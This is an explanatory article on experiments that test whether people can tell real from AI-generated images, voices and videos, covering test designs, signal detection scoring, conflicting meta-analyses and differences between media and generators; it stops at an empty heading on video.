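# Can people tell real from AI-generated media? What experiments measure and what they miss

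## How do researchers test whether people can tell real from AI-generated media?

Synthetic media are images, sound recordings and videos that an AI system has made or substantially altered. A face swap puts one person's face onto another person in a photograph or video. Lip-syncing software redraws a speaker's mouth to fit new words. Voice cloning imitates a particular person, either by reading typed text aloud or by converting a recording of someone else. Newer systems can produce an entire photograph or video clip from a written description alone. The AI model that produces an item is called its generator. A deepfake is a piece of synthetic media that shows a person, real or invented, doing or saying something that never happened. The systematic review *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* (Somoray, Miller and Holmes, 2025) traces the word to a Reddit user, u/deepfakes, who shared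 such videos in 2017.

Since about 2020, researchers have run experiments to find out whether people can tell AI-generated media from real media. They want to measure discernment, which means recognising synthetic items as synthetic and real items as real. A good test has to track both fakes judged real and real items judged fake, because someone who calls every picture fake will catch all the fakes but has no discernment.

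### The standard test

In the most common design among the 40 studies Somoray and colleagues reviewed, participants see or hear one item at a time and say whether it is fake or authentic. Nineteen of the studies used this design.

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, used this design to study the kinds of photographs people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Their stimulus set, the collection of items from which participants are shown a selection, contained 200 real photographs and 1,200 synthetic counterparts. To make the counterparts, they had an AI model describe each real photograph in detail and gave the descriptions to six image generators. Because every fake copies the subject of a real photograph, participants can't do well just by noticing differences in subject matter.

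Next, the researchers recruited adults online, did not require forensic training, and told them that some of the images might be AI-generated. Each participant saw ten real and ten synthetic images, one at a time, and could not zoom in. For each image they chose "Real", "Synthetic" or "Unsure", rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and ticked one or more reasons. The results cover only the 136 people who finished, out of 205 who began.

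Other studies use the same basic design but change the details. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government analysts unlimited time and let them zoom. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 Americans 18 silent, looping video clips, nine from generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3 and nine filmed by people. The clips came in pairs on the same topic, and no participant saw both clips in a pair. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, had 1,664 people judge 20 portraits each, most of them on phones. Their pool held 70 photographs and 140 AI portraits instead of equal numbers of each.

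Researchers usually don't tell participants the right answers until the end. Kim and Kim gave feedback only in four practice trials. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, gave none in their test of cloned voices, reasoning that people who receive a fraudulent phone call don't learn at the time that the voice is fake.

Warning participants at the start makes these experiments less realistic. Participants in *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) read that some videos "may be real" and others "may be fake" before they judged any. Mai and colleagues also warned their listeners, without revealing the proportion of fakes, and the listeners called 32% of the genuine clips fake. The researchers suspected that the warning had made people more sceptical. People scrolling through a news feed get no such warning, which limits how well any of these scores reflect ordinary life.

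### From answers to scores

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. Two other rates give more information. The hit rate is the share of synthetic items that participants call synthetic, and the false alarm rate is the share of real items that they call synthetic. A participant can raise the hit rate just by answering "synthetic" more often, but the false alarm rate will rise too.

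To separate skill from that kind of bias, researchers use signal detection theory, which psychologists first used in studies of perception, for instance to test whether a listener could hear a tone. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain it in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. When applied to fakes, the theory assumes that every item gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. Synthetic items give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, so some real photographs look more fake than some synthetic ones. The viewer answers "fake" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average impressions that fake and real items give. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point, which favors neither answer.

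Researchers calculate both from the two rates:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 50% to 60% raises z by 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% raises it by 1.1. A d' of zero means the viewer cannot separate real from synthetic. With synthetic items as the signal, a negative c means the viewer leans towards answering "synthetic", and a positive c means the viewer leans towards "real".

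Suppose two viewers take a test with 50 fakes and 50 real items. Viewer A labels 80% of the fakes and 40% of the real items as fake. Viewer B labels 60% of the fakes and 20% of the real items as fake.

| | Viewer A | Viewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| d' | 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.1 | 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.1 |
| c | −½ (0.84 − 0.25) = −0.29 | −½ (0.25 − 0.84) = +0.29 |

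Suppose two people each judge 50 fake and 50 real items. A gets 40 fakes and 30 real items right, and B gets 30 fakes and 40 real items right, so both score 70 out of 100. Their d' is also the same, which means they are equally good at telling fake from real. But A calls items fake more readily, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure. As a result, B mistakes 20 fakes for real, twice as many as A, and A mistakes 20 real items for fake, twice as many as B.

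Accuracy can also make equally able people look unequal. Viewer C has the same d' of 1.1 as A and B but leans much harder towards "fake", with a c of −1. C calls 94% of the fakes fake, along with 67% of the real items, and so scores only 63%. Judged by that score alone, C would seem worse than A and B at telling real from fake, but C is only more inclined to answer "fake".

Some AI models that take these tests lean heavily towards one answer. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), human viewers had almost no leaning: they were right about 85.7% of the photographs and 84.7% of the AI portraits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96.2% of the AI portraits, but only 31.8% of the photographs. Tan and colleagues found the reverse in OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which accepted every real photograph in their legal set and caught 32%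 of the fakes. Averaging each model's scores on real and synthetic items gives 64% for Claude and 66% for GPT-5.1, although Claude rejected most real photographs and GPT-5.1 rejected none. Raw accuracy also misleads when a set has many more fakes than real photographs. The models saw all 1,400 of Tan and colleagues' images, six fakes for each real photograph, so GPT-5.1's raw accuracy was 41.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

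Human leanings are milder, though an average can hide them. In Xue and colleagues' video test, the mean c was 0.024, practically neutral, but its standard deviation across participants was 0.41. Each person saw only 18 clips, so some of that spread is due to chance, but leanings as strong as A's and B's must still be fairly common. Before any training, Kamali and colleagues' analysts correctly identified 78% of the AI images and 67% of the real ones, which gives a c of about −0.17, a mild version of viewer A's leaning.

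Asking people which way they lean is a poor substitute for computing the bias measure c from their answers. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), 70% of one group and 89% of another said they were inclined to answer "AI-generated" when they could not decide. But the second group had recognised only 40% of the AI images in the test. If those people really did answer "AI-generated" whenever they were in doubt, they should have caught more.

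The formulas assume that impressions of real and synthetic items follow bell curves of equal width, which cannot be tested with simple yes-or-no answers alone. If the assumption is wrong, d' shifts with the viewer's leaning, although it is meant to be independent of it. The formulas also fail for perfect scores, because z(100%) is infinite. Xue and colleagues used a common correction that adds half a hit and half a false alarm to each person's counts, and one item to each of the real and synthetic totals. Someone who spots nine fakes out of nine then has a hit rate of 95%.

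### How the answer format changes the score

Tan and colleagues let participants answer "Unsure" so that they would not have to guess. Participants did so in 146 of 2,720 answers, and the researchers excluded those answers when they calculated accuracy, which was 64.8%. Accuracy would have been 61.3% if they had counted every "Unsure" as wrong, and 64.0% if they had counted half as right, as expected from random guessing. The method makes little difference here, although 94 of the 146 "Unsure" answers were about real images, so excluding them removes more uncertainty about real images than about fakes. It makes a large difference when many people are unsure. Somoray and colleagues cite a study that asked viewers of a deepfake whether Barack Obama had really uttered an insult in it. In that study, 50.8% recognized that he had not, 16% believed that he had, and 33.2% were uncertain. The success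 rate is about half if all viewers are counted, and 76% if the uncertain ones are excluded.

Results from rating scales depend even more on how researchers score the answers. In a 2022 experiment, Groh and colleagues gave people a slider that ran from complete confidence that a video was not a deepfake to complete confidence that it was. A participant who answered "82% confident this is a DeepFake" and was right earned 0.82. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) converted answers from the same experiment into yes-or-no choices and randomly assigned answers at the exact midpoint to one side. A participant who always set the slider at 60% on the correct side would score 60% by the original method and 100% by the later one.

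Some studies ask instead how authentic a video seems, on a scale from 1 to 7. In one that Somoray and colleagues cite, viewers gave a deepfake 3.70 and the authentic video 4.18. Those averages suggest that viewers noticed some difference, but researchers can't calculate a percentage correct from ratings without choosing a cut-off below which a video counts as "fake". Unlike yes-or-no answers, ratings let researchers try each possible cut-off, trace how the hit rate and the false alarm rate rise together, and check whether the bell curves are equally wide.

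A test can also show a real and a synthetic item together and ask which is the fake. A viewer's leaning toward "real" or "fake" doesn't affect this score, because the viewer compares the two items with each other instead of judging each against a bar. Stanislaw and Todorov calculate the expected score by dividing d' by the square root of 2 and converting the result back into a percentage. Viewers A and B and the suspicious viewer C, who all have a d' of 1.1, would each score 78%.

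Scores on pairs are thus higher than scores on single items, even when people's skill is the same. Mai and colleagues randomly assigned listeners to one format or the other, using the same voice clips. Listeners who heard one clip at a time were right 70.35% of the time, with a hit rate of 73% and a false alarm rate of 32%. Listeners who heard pairs were right 85.59% of the time. The single-clip rates give a d' of about 1.07, which predicts roughly 78% on pairs, so the change of format explains about half of the gain. The rest probably came from the material, because both clips in a pair contained the same sentence and listeners could compare them word by word. Pooling listeners who lean toward different answers also makes d' come out a little too low. Mai and colleagues call the pair test unrealistic, because somebody who receives a suspicious recording seldom has a genuine one of the same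 words to compare it with.

### Why errors on real items matter

The liar's dividend is the benefit a person gains by claiming that genuine evidence against them is fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named it in *Deep Fakes* in 2019 and argued that it grows as the public learns how convincing fakes can be, because a sceptical audience is more likely to doubt a real recording.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) distinguishes two ways a politician might benefit from falsely claiming that something is a deepfake: the claim can make people uncertain what to believe, or it can rally loyal supporters against an attack. Detection tests bear on the uncertainty, mainly through the false alarm rate, which is the share of real items that people call fake. Of 100 genuine recordings, viewer A would reject 40 without any prompting and viewer B would reject 20, so a guilty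 politician would be better off with an audience of As. Accuracy does not reveal this difference, and neither does a test with pairs, since participants never have the chance to reject a real item.

The false alarm rate also varies with the kind of evidence. Tan and colleagues' participants called 35.8% of real photographs synthetic overall, but 27.5% of those showing defective products and 51.3% of those showing receipts. About half the time, then, they would have agreed with someone who falsely claimed that a genuine receipt was fake. But they had just heard that fakes might be present, and nobody with something to hide was urging them to doubt a particular picture, so the false alarm rate is at best a rough guide to how many people would believe a false denial.

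## How often are people right on average?

Two research teams have each combined the results of many earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. Both found that people are right about 56% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. One team concluded that people do no better than chance, and the other concluded that they do better.

In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) combined results from 56 papers, with 86,155 participants, that measured how well people detect high-quality deepfakes in text, audio, images and video. They last searched for papers in October 2024. Pooled accuracy was 55.54%, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) of 48.87% to 62.10%. Because this range includes 50%, they reported that detection was not significantly above chance.

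*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 51 experiments from 36 studies, with 13,197 participants, all using still pictures of faces. Human brains process faces in a specialised way, and the team wanted to know whether this helps people spot fake ones. Participants were right 56.1% of the time on average, which was significantly above chance. They were right more often about real faces than about fake ones.

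### Why the same average led to two conclusions

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Diel and colleagues' average is 5.5 points above 50%, and their interval extends about 6.6 points either side, so it just includes 50%. Stockner and colleagues' average is 6.1 points above 50%, so an interval extending about half a point less on each side would exclude 50%. Diel and colleagues' result doesn't rule out guessing, but it doesn't show that people are guessing either, because the interval also includes 60%.

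The interval is wide despite the 86,155 participants because results varied so much between studies, which statisticians call heterogeneity. If every study had been measuring the same underlying rate, and each person had given just one answer, the interval would have reached about a third of a point either side of the average. The real one is some twenty times wider. When studies differ this much, the uncertainty depends mostly on how many there are and how far apart their results lie, and adding participants to each one hardly helps. Diel and colleagues' accuracy figure rests on 67 results. If those counted about equally, an interval that wide means a typical result lay more than 20 points from the average, so a new experiment would usually not come out near 56%.

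Stockner and colleagues also found significant heterogeneity in accuracy, which varied with the year of publication, the quality of the study, the type of deepfake and how participants gave their answers.

The inclusion rules explain some of the difference in precision. Text made up 15 of Diel and colleagues' 67 results, and people did worst on it, at 52%, but leaving it out barely changes the average. The other three kinds of media, weighted by their number of results, average about 56.6%. The number of results on any one kind of media matters more. Diel and colleagues had 18 results on images, with an average of 53.16% and an interval from 42.12% to 64.64%, while Stockner and colleagues had 51 experiments on faces alone. With the same spread between studies, going from 18 results to 51 would shrink the interval to about 6.7 points either side, still slightly too wide to exclude chance.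 So the face experiments probably agreed with one another somewhat better than the image results did, possibly because the two averages don't count the same thing.

### How an odds ratio became "39% accuracy"

Besides pooling percentages, Diel and colleagues pooled 62 results as odds ratios and got 0.64, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.79. Their abstract describes this as "indicating 39% detection accuracy, below chance". The paper's preprint, *As good as chance*, words it as a 39% chance of detecting deepfakes. Taken at face value, this means people would do better by reversing their answers.

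Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so someone who is right 75% of the time has odds of 0.75/0.25, or 3. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a percentage. The figure of 0.64 is an odds ratio, which is one set of odds divided by another. Converting it the same way gives 0.64/1.64, or 39%, but this is the percentage of right answers only if the comparison group's odds were 1, meaning that it was right exactly half the time.

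The comparison is most likely between fake items and real ones: the odds of being right about a fake, divided by the odds of being right about something genuine. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, cite the meta-analysis as showing that manipulated videos are harder to identify than authentic ones, so it must have compared the two. Ceartas' *Measuring Deepfake Detection Accuracy* (2025), a web report by a company that sells content protection, draws on the meta-analysis and gives both rates: 55.54% for fakes and 68.08% for real items. A vendor's summary is weak evidence by itself, but the arithmetic supports it:

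| | Fake items | Real items |
|---|---|---|
| Share judged correctly | 55.54% | 68.08% |
| Odds of being right | 1.25 | 2.13 |

Dividing 1.25 by 2.13 gives 0.59, which is inside the published interval of 0.52 to 0.79. The figures need not match exactly, because the percentages and the odds ratios come from different sets of results. A ratio of 0.64 and a rate of 68.08% on real items imply that people were right about 58% of fakes, not 39%.

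If the ratio instead compares people with pure guessing, whose odds are 1, then 39% would be the correct conversion, but the same literature would have produced two estimates of the same ability, 39% and 56%. The gap also appears in every kind of media. The converted figures for audio, images, text and video are 45%, 35%, 40% and 40%, each 12 to 18 points below the percentage that Diel and colleagues pooled directly. On either reading, the 39% should not be compared with a percentage correct, and it is not evidence that people do worse than chance.

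If the Ceartas figures are right, the 55.54% is a hit rate and should be compared with the false alarm rate, not with 50%, because someone who is only guessing has equal hit and false alarm rates. The false alarm rate here would be about 32%, so people would have called fakes "fake" much more often than they called real items "fake". The two rates would give a d' of about 0.6, a little over half the 1.1 of viewers A and B in the earlier example, and an accuracy of around 60% on an evenly split test.

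This would also explain why Diel and colleagues' results are so scattered, because hit rates also reflect people's leaning toward one answer and so vary more than accuracy does. However, Diel and colleagues also pooled d' directly and found no significant difference from chance, which counts against this more hopeful reading. That was a weak test, because only eight of their 137 results were for d', while 67 were percentages and 62 were odds ratios.

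### The case for not averaging at all

Somoray, Miller and Holmes reviewed much the same literature but decided against a meta-analysis because they judged that the designs and measures varied too much to combine. They searched up to December 2023 and summarised the findings of 40 studies in words. The studies' samples ranged from 19 to 11,088 people.

Their examples show why these studies are hard to pool. In one study, 6 of 20 participants identified every video correctly, but we can't calculate the share of correct answers from that without knowing how many videos each person saw. If each person saw four, 30% of people would get a perfect score when each answer had a 74% chance of being right. With ten videos, that chance would have to be 89%.

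Other researchers asked for ratings and reported the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen real item. In one set of videos, people scored 0.870. That corresponds to being right 87% of the time when picking the fake from a pair. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the same people would be right about 79% of the time when judging one video at a time. Still other researchers didn't mention fakes and noted whether viewers brought up anything suspicious on their own. Detection rates in those studies ranged from 0% to 83.5%.

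When researchers did ask people directly whether an item was fake, average accuracy in the review by Somoray and colleagues ranged from 57.6% to 75.43%. Even the lowest figure is higher than either meta-analytic average, but the review covered different material. It left out text, and it left out wholly invented faces because it focused on deepfakes that imitate an existing person. Most of what remained was face-swapped or lip-synced video with sound, in which viewers can look for flaws in movement and speech as well as in the picture.

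Somoray and colleagues therefore had good reason not to pool the results. But a range is even less useful than an average for predicting how well an ordinary person will do, and readers who want a single number will pick one end of it.

### Large quizzes and the people who choose to play them

A single huge test avoids the problem of mismatched measures. The best known is Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz, which Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed for one week in August 2024. Around 12,500 people finished at least one game of 15 images. The images came at random from a pool of about 350 real pictures and more than 700 made or altered by AI, with generators including DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers counted roughly 287,000 judgments, of which 62% were right. (They also counted 17,340 completed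 games, which at 15 images each would make only 260,100 judgments. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and it is too small to matter much for the percentage.)

Roca and colleagues describe this as only slightly better than flipping a coin. But about two thirds of the images shown were AI-generated, so a player who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%, more than the average player did. Players still had a modest ability to tell the two kinds of image apart. They recognised 63% of the AI images and, judging from the totals, roughly 60% of the real ones. Together these rates give a d' of just under 0.6, almost the same as the figure implied by the Ceartas rates.

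The large sample makes the 62% a very precise measure of how the players did, but it doesn't make the players typical. They came across a game about spotting AI images and chose to play it, and the analysis left out anyone who quit partway. People already interested in AI images are more likely to start, and people who find the game frustrating are more likely to stop. Some also played more than once, so keen players count for more.

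The best direct comparison suggests that the quiz doesn't overstate what ordinary people can do, despite the evidence above that it does. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) compared two groups who took the same test of real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. One was 501 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find study participants, and the other was 41,313 people who had found the test through search engines or the news. The second group did slightly worse. They were right 83% of the time on video with sound, against 86% for the recruits, and 74% of the time on audio alone, against 81%.

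Practice explains some of the gap between recruits and visitors, but probably not most of it. Participants learned the right answer after every item, and the recruits judged about 32 items each while the visitors judged about ten. But the recruits' accuracy rose by only 0.12 percentage points with each item seen, which would account for a gap of one or two points. Perhaps visitors to a website try less hard than people who have signed up for a study. Self-selection brings in people who are more interested and also people who are less careful, and nobody can predict which effect will be larger in a given quiz.

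The choice of pictures seems to matter more than who volunteers. In three tests on public websites, volunteers judging still images averaged from 54% to 85%. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, ran a quiz that spread mainly through personal networks, social media and professional contacts. He thought his 165 players were probably more familiar with AI than most people, but they were right only 54% of the time. He had generated several Midjourney v7 pictures from each prompt and kept the most realistic. In a test described by Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, more than 50,000 people recognised 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs. They could stop whenever they liked, and one judged more than 500 images. Kim and Kim found an average of 85.2% on portraits by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3.

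### What an average of old fakes can say about new ones

Every pooled figure describes the generators that researchers had when they ran their studies. Diel and colleagues finished searching for studies in October 2024, so their average includes no results for generators released since, such as GPT-5's image tool or the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.

Newer fakes are not always harder to spot. Roca and colleagues think their own 62% probably overstates people's ability today, because generators have improved. But Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people, each on faces from one of five generators, and found no steady decline with newer generators. Before any training, people judging one image at a time were right 56% to 58% of the time with StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020. They were right 88% to 89% of the time with Stable Diffusion 3.5,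 from 2024, and 75% to 82% with GPT-5, from 2025.

The average across all five generators in that experiment is about 72%. It would have been lower if Guo and colleagues had included another generator like StyleGAN2, and higher if they had included another like Stable Diffusion 3.5, even with no change in people's ability. A meta-analysis has the same weakness, except that its mix of generators results from hundreds of separate decisions about which images were easy to obtain. Guo and colleagues note that most earlier work on fake face images used older generators, especially StyleGAN2. Stockner and colleagues' average of 56.1% is almost exactly what Guo and colleagues measured for StyleGAN2 alone. That may be a coincidence, but the 56.1% could largely reflect how well people recognise images from a generator that is now six years old.

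*Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a systematic review of text, images and voices, drew its 30 studies from records dated 2025 and 2026, and concluded that accuracy varied widely but generally clustered around chance. Limiting a review to recent papers doesn't ensure that the fakes are recent, though, because studies are published after the fakes are made. Roca and colleagues' paper came out in July 2025 but reports games played in August 2024 with generators that were even older.

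Viewers change over time too. Roca and colleagues suspect that people have learned to recognise the polished, studio-like look of images from DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. The fakes that most often fooled their players looked realistic but amateurish. If that is right, accuracy can rise while a popular style stays the same and drop when a new generator produces a different look. An old average therefore couldn't be brought up to date by adjusting it by a fixed amount each year.

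The pooled averages therefore support only the claim that, up to 2024, people who knew they were looking for fakes did modestly better than guessing on average, with results varying enormously from one test to the next. For today's fakes, a single experiment with named generators and known dates is a better guide. Kim and Kim present their 85.2% as a snapshot of portraits made in July 2025 and judged between August 2025 and January 2026.

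## Are images, voices or videos hardest to judge?

People tend to judge video with sound slightly more accurately than pictures or voices alone, but no medium is hardest in every test. The generator usually makes more difference than the medium. We can't rank the media by comparing separate studies, because each uses its own fakes, so the most useful evidence comes from researchers who tested several media in one project.

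### Two projects that compared media

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, had 1,276 people classify real and synthetic images, sound clips, silent videos and videos with sound. The researchers designed their online surveys to feel like a news feed, without features such as instant feedback. Participants were right 51.2% of the time overall. They scored 49.4% on images, 50.7% on silent video, 53.7% on sound alone and 54.5% on video with sound.

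Only five percentage points separate the hardest medium from the easiest, and some of that gap could come from the particular items in each group. A comparison of 30 videos avoids this problem, because the same videos appeared with sound in one survey and without it in another. Participants were right about them 55.9% of the time with sound and 50.7% without. In Groh and colleagues' test with political speeches, people also did better on video with sound than on audio alone.

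Sound probably helps because it gives people a second place to find flaws. Participants caught 49% of the clips in which both picture and sound were synthetic, but only 43.4% of those that paired a synthetic picture with genuine sound. Understanding the language also helps. Accuracy was 54.5% for clips in a language the participant spoke fluently and 51.3% for clips in a foreign one. This difference appeared even in silent videos, where mouth movements were the only trace of the language.

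These effects are small, and participants could barely tell real items from synthetic ones. They called 38.8% of synthetic items fake, but also 35.4% of real items, which gives a d' of about 0.1. *As Good as a Coin Toss*, as published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, suggests that people do worse in news-feed conditions than in ordinary experiments. But the study had no comparison group that judged the same items outside a feed, so its fakes may just have been hard to detect.

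*Is this real?*, by Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues at the University of Florida (2026), reports a much wider gap between images and videos. In the first study, 2,203 undergraduates each rated 200 faces on a scale from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). Half were photographs and half were generated by StyleGAN2. The students were right 49% of the time, calling 31% of the generated faces and 33% of the real ones fake. In the second study, 1,901 other undergraduates watched 70 ten-second videos of people talking to the camera, half of them deepfakes made by methods such as face-swapping. They were right 63% of the time. They recognised 75% of the real videos and 50% of the fakes, which gives a d' of about 0.7.

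Detection software showed the reverse pattern, doing better on still images than on video. The better of two image programs classified 97% of the faces correctly, while the better of two video programs was right 49% of the time. That video program labeled 83% of the fake videos as fake, but also 86% of the real ones. Neither video program had been trained on this collection, so the result mostly shows how badly such programs perform on unfamiliar material.

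In the University of Florida's news release about the study, *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans*, the psychologist Brian Cahill says that videos have more cues for the brain to pick up. The release suggests that students noticed inconsistencies in movement, facial expression and timing. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test which cues the students used, and the images and videos differed in more than movement. The researchers removed generated faces with visible flaws before the test. They chose the videos for good lighting, clear sound and a single speaker facing the camera, criteria that don't measure how convincing the fakes were. The 14-point gap is therefore between images from one generator, with the visibly flawed ones removed, and an ordinary sample of other people's face swaps.

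### Faces: from "more human than human" to mixed results

In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found that participants couldn't tell StyleGAN2 faces from photographs and rated the generated faces as more trustworthy (*AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*).

*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the answers of 315 of those participants and found that the average combined different results for White and non-White faces. With non-White faces, participants were guessing, judging 50.5% of the generated faces and 51.3% of the real ones to be human. With White faces they did worse than guessing, judging 69.5% of the generated faces and only 52.2% of the real ones to be human. Miller and colleagues called this effect hyperrealism. They found it again with 124 new participants, who judged 65.9% of the generated White faces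 and 51.1% of the real ones to be human.

The new participants' average d' was −0.49. A d' below zero means that people perceive a difference between the two groups but draw the wrong conclusion from it. Miller and colleagues attribute this to StyleGAN2's training data, in which about 69% of the faces were White. They argue that a generator tends to reproduce the most common features of its training data, so its White faces come out unusually average. Average faces seem familiar, and viewers take familiarity as a sign that a face is real. In a second experiment with 610 people, the researchers identified features that viewers misread in this way, including facial proportions, familiarity and how memorable a face is. A machine-learning model that used the same kinds of features separated the two groups accurately, so the pictures did contain enough information to tell them apart.

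Some people correctly take an average-looking face as a sign of AI. PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* describes an experiment by James Dunn of UNSW Sydney and his colleagues with 125 people, including 36 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The more average a face looked, the more likely the super-recognisers were to call it AI-generated. Ordinary viewers showed no such pattern.

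Later work suggests that hyperrealism occurs only with one generator's White faces. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) used real faces from the same photo collection as Nightingale and Farid, but its synthetic faces came from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each of 172 participants saw 20 real and 20 synthetic faces for 2.75 seconds apiece. They judged 74% of the real faces and 43% of the synthetic ones to be real, so they were right 65.5% of the time. They also rated the Firefly faces as slightly more distinctive than the real ones, the opposite of what the averageness explanation predicts. Guo and colleagues' comparison of five generators is consistent with these results, since their participants did far better on Stable Diffusion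 3.5 than on StyleGAN2.

But people can also fail to spot faces made with newer tools. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), participants could not tell ChatGPT's pictures of invented people or celebrities from real photographs. Having extra real photographs of the person for comparison, or knowing the celebrity's face well, helped only a little. Yet Kim and Kim's participants did well on portraits that came partly from ChatGPT-4o, so pictures from the same company's tools can be easy or nearly impossible to judge.

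A still picture offers few cues, and viewers can't see the face move. Ivory and colleagues asked participants how much they had relied on each of eight features. Only reliance on skin smoothness was associated with better accuracy, presumably because Firefly makes skin too smooth. A generator that produced rougher skin would remove this advantage.

Faces may also be harder to judge than other subjects. Cooke and colleagues' participants correctly judged 46.6% of images with human faces, 49.9% with food, 51.7% with animals and 54.7% with landscapes. The team thinks faulty parts are easier to notice in objects because people look at an object part by part but take in a face as a whole. They didn't test that explanation, and the differences are small.

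### Voices: short clips and outdated clues

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The person who made the recording used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that can clone a voice from a short sample. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) used the same service to clone the voices of 220 American speakers, then ran two tests.

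In the first, 300 listeners heard clips one at a time, averaging about five seconds each, and said whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, a d' of about 0.7. Listeners in three earlier experiments were right between 70% and 80% of the time, but none of those experiments used the best commercial cloning tools.

The second test was more relevant to fraud. Another 304 listeners heard two clips and said whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices might be synthetic. The typical listener said "same" every time when both clips were real recordings of one speaker, and 83% of the time when one was a clone. For two different people with similar voices, the figure was only 11%. Clones therefore fooled people about who was speaking more often than about whether the voice was real.

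These listeners did not know the speakers, unlike a parent who gets a call in their child's cloned voice. People have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, according to *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, so a clone of a familiar voice may be less convincing to them. That study also tested unfamiliar voices. Its listeners often took clones for human voices, but no more often than they did real recordings, so it found no equivalent of the StyleGAN2 effect for voices.

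A voice offers cues in its rhythm, emphasis, breathing and hesitations. Barrington and colleagues' listeners most often mentioned inflection, breathing and background noise, but background noise was not a useful cue. Every listener judged six of the recordings correctly. All six were real, five were unscripted, and they contained mouth clicks and "ums". In a small follow-up with 30 listeners and 25 new clips, median accuracy was 56.7% on scripted speech, 76.7% on unscripted speech and 83.3% on clips that combined the two. Longer clips were also easier to judge, but unscripted clips were usually longer, so the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. They suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions.

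Ivory and colleagues' results fit that advice. Their test also used ElevenLabs clones, but the clips came from people reading a standard passage, lasted less than three seconds on average, and played only once. Listeners were right 54% of the time, about ten points lower than in Barrington and colleagues' test. The two studies differ on whether listening for breathing helps. Ivory and colleagues found that people who did so were slightly more accurate, while in Barrington and colleagues' test the worst listeners relied on breathing more than the best.

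Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, gave 47 American listeners a more demanding task. The listeners could play each of 20 clips as often as they liked, and marked every passage that sounded fake. Five clips were genuine, five were entirely synthetic, and ten mixed genuine speech with synthetic passages. The group as a whole correctly classified none of the five synthetic clips, so Erscoi and Kinnunen conclude that listeners did worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech.

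That conclusion depends heavily on the scoring. The researchers divided each clip into slices of a fifth of a second and counted every unmarked synthetic slice as a miss. A listener who was sure that a whole clip was fake, but flagged it only once, would have been scored as missing nearly all of it. A clip counted as recognised only if the group's marks covered more than 70% of it. None of the five synthetic clips reached that threshold, so all five counted as "partially synthetic". Listeners still noticed something wrong, marking 8.3% of the slices in fully synthetic clips and 3.6% of those in genuine ones, and rating the synthetic clips lower in quality.

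Listeners marked 29.3% of the synthetic slices in the mixed clips, against 8.3% in the fully synthetic clips, probably because they could compare a fake passage with the genuine speech just before or after it. The researchers also varied what listeners believed about the source, for example by labeling a clip as coming from a verified source. None of these changes reliably affected accuracy by itself.

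### Video: three kinds of fake

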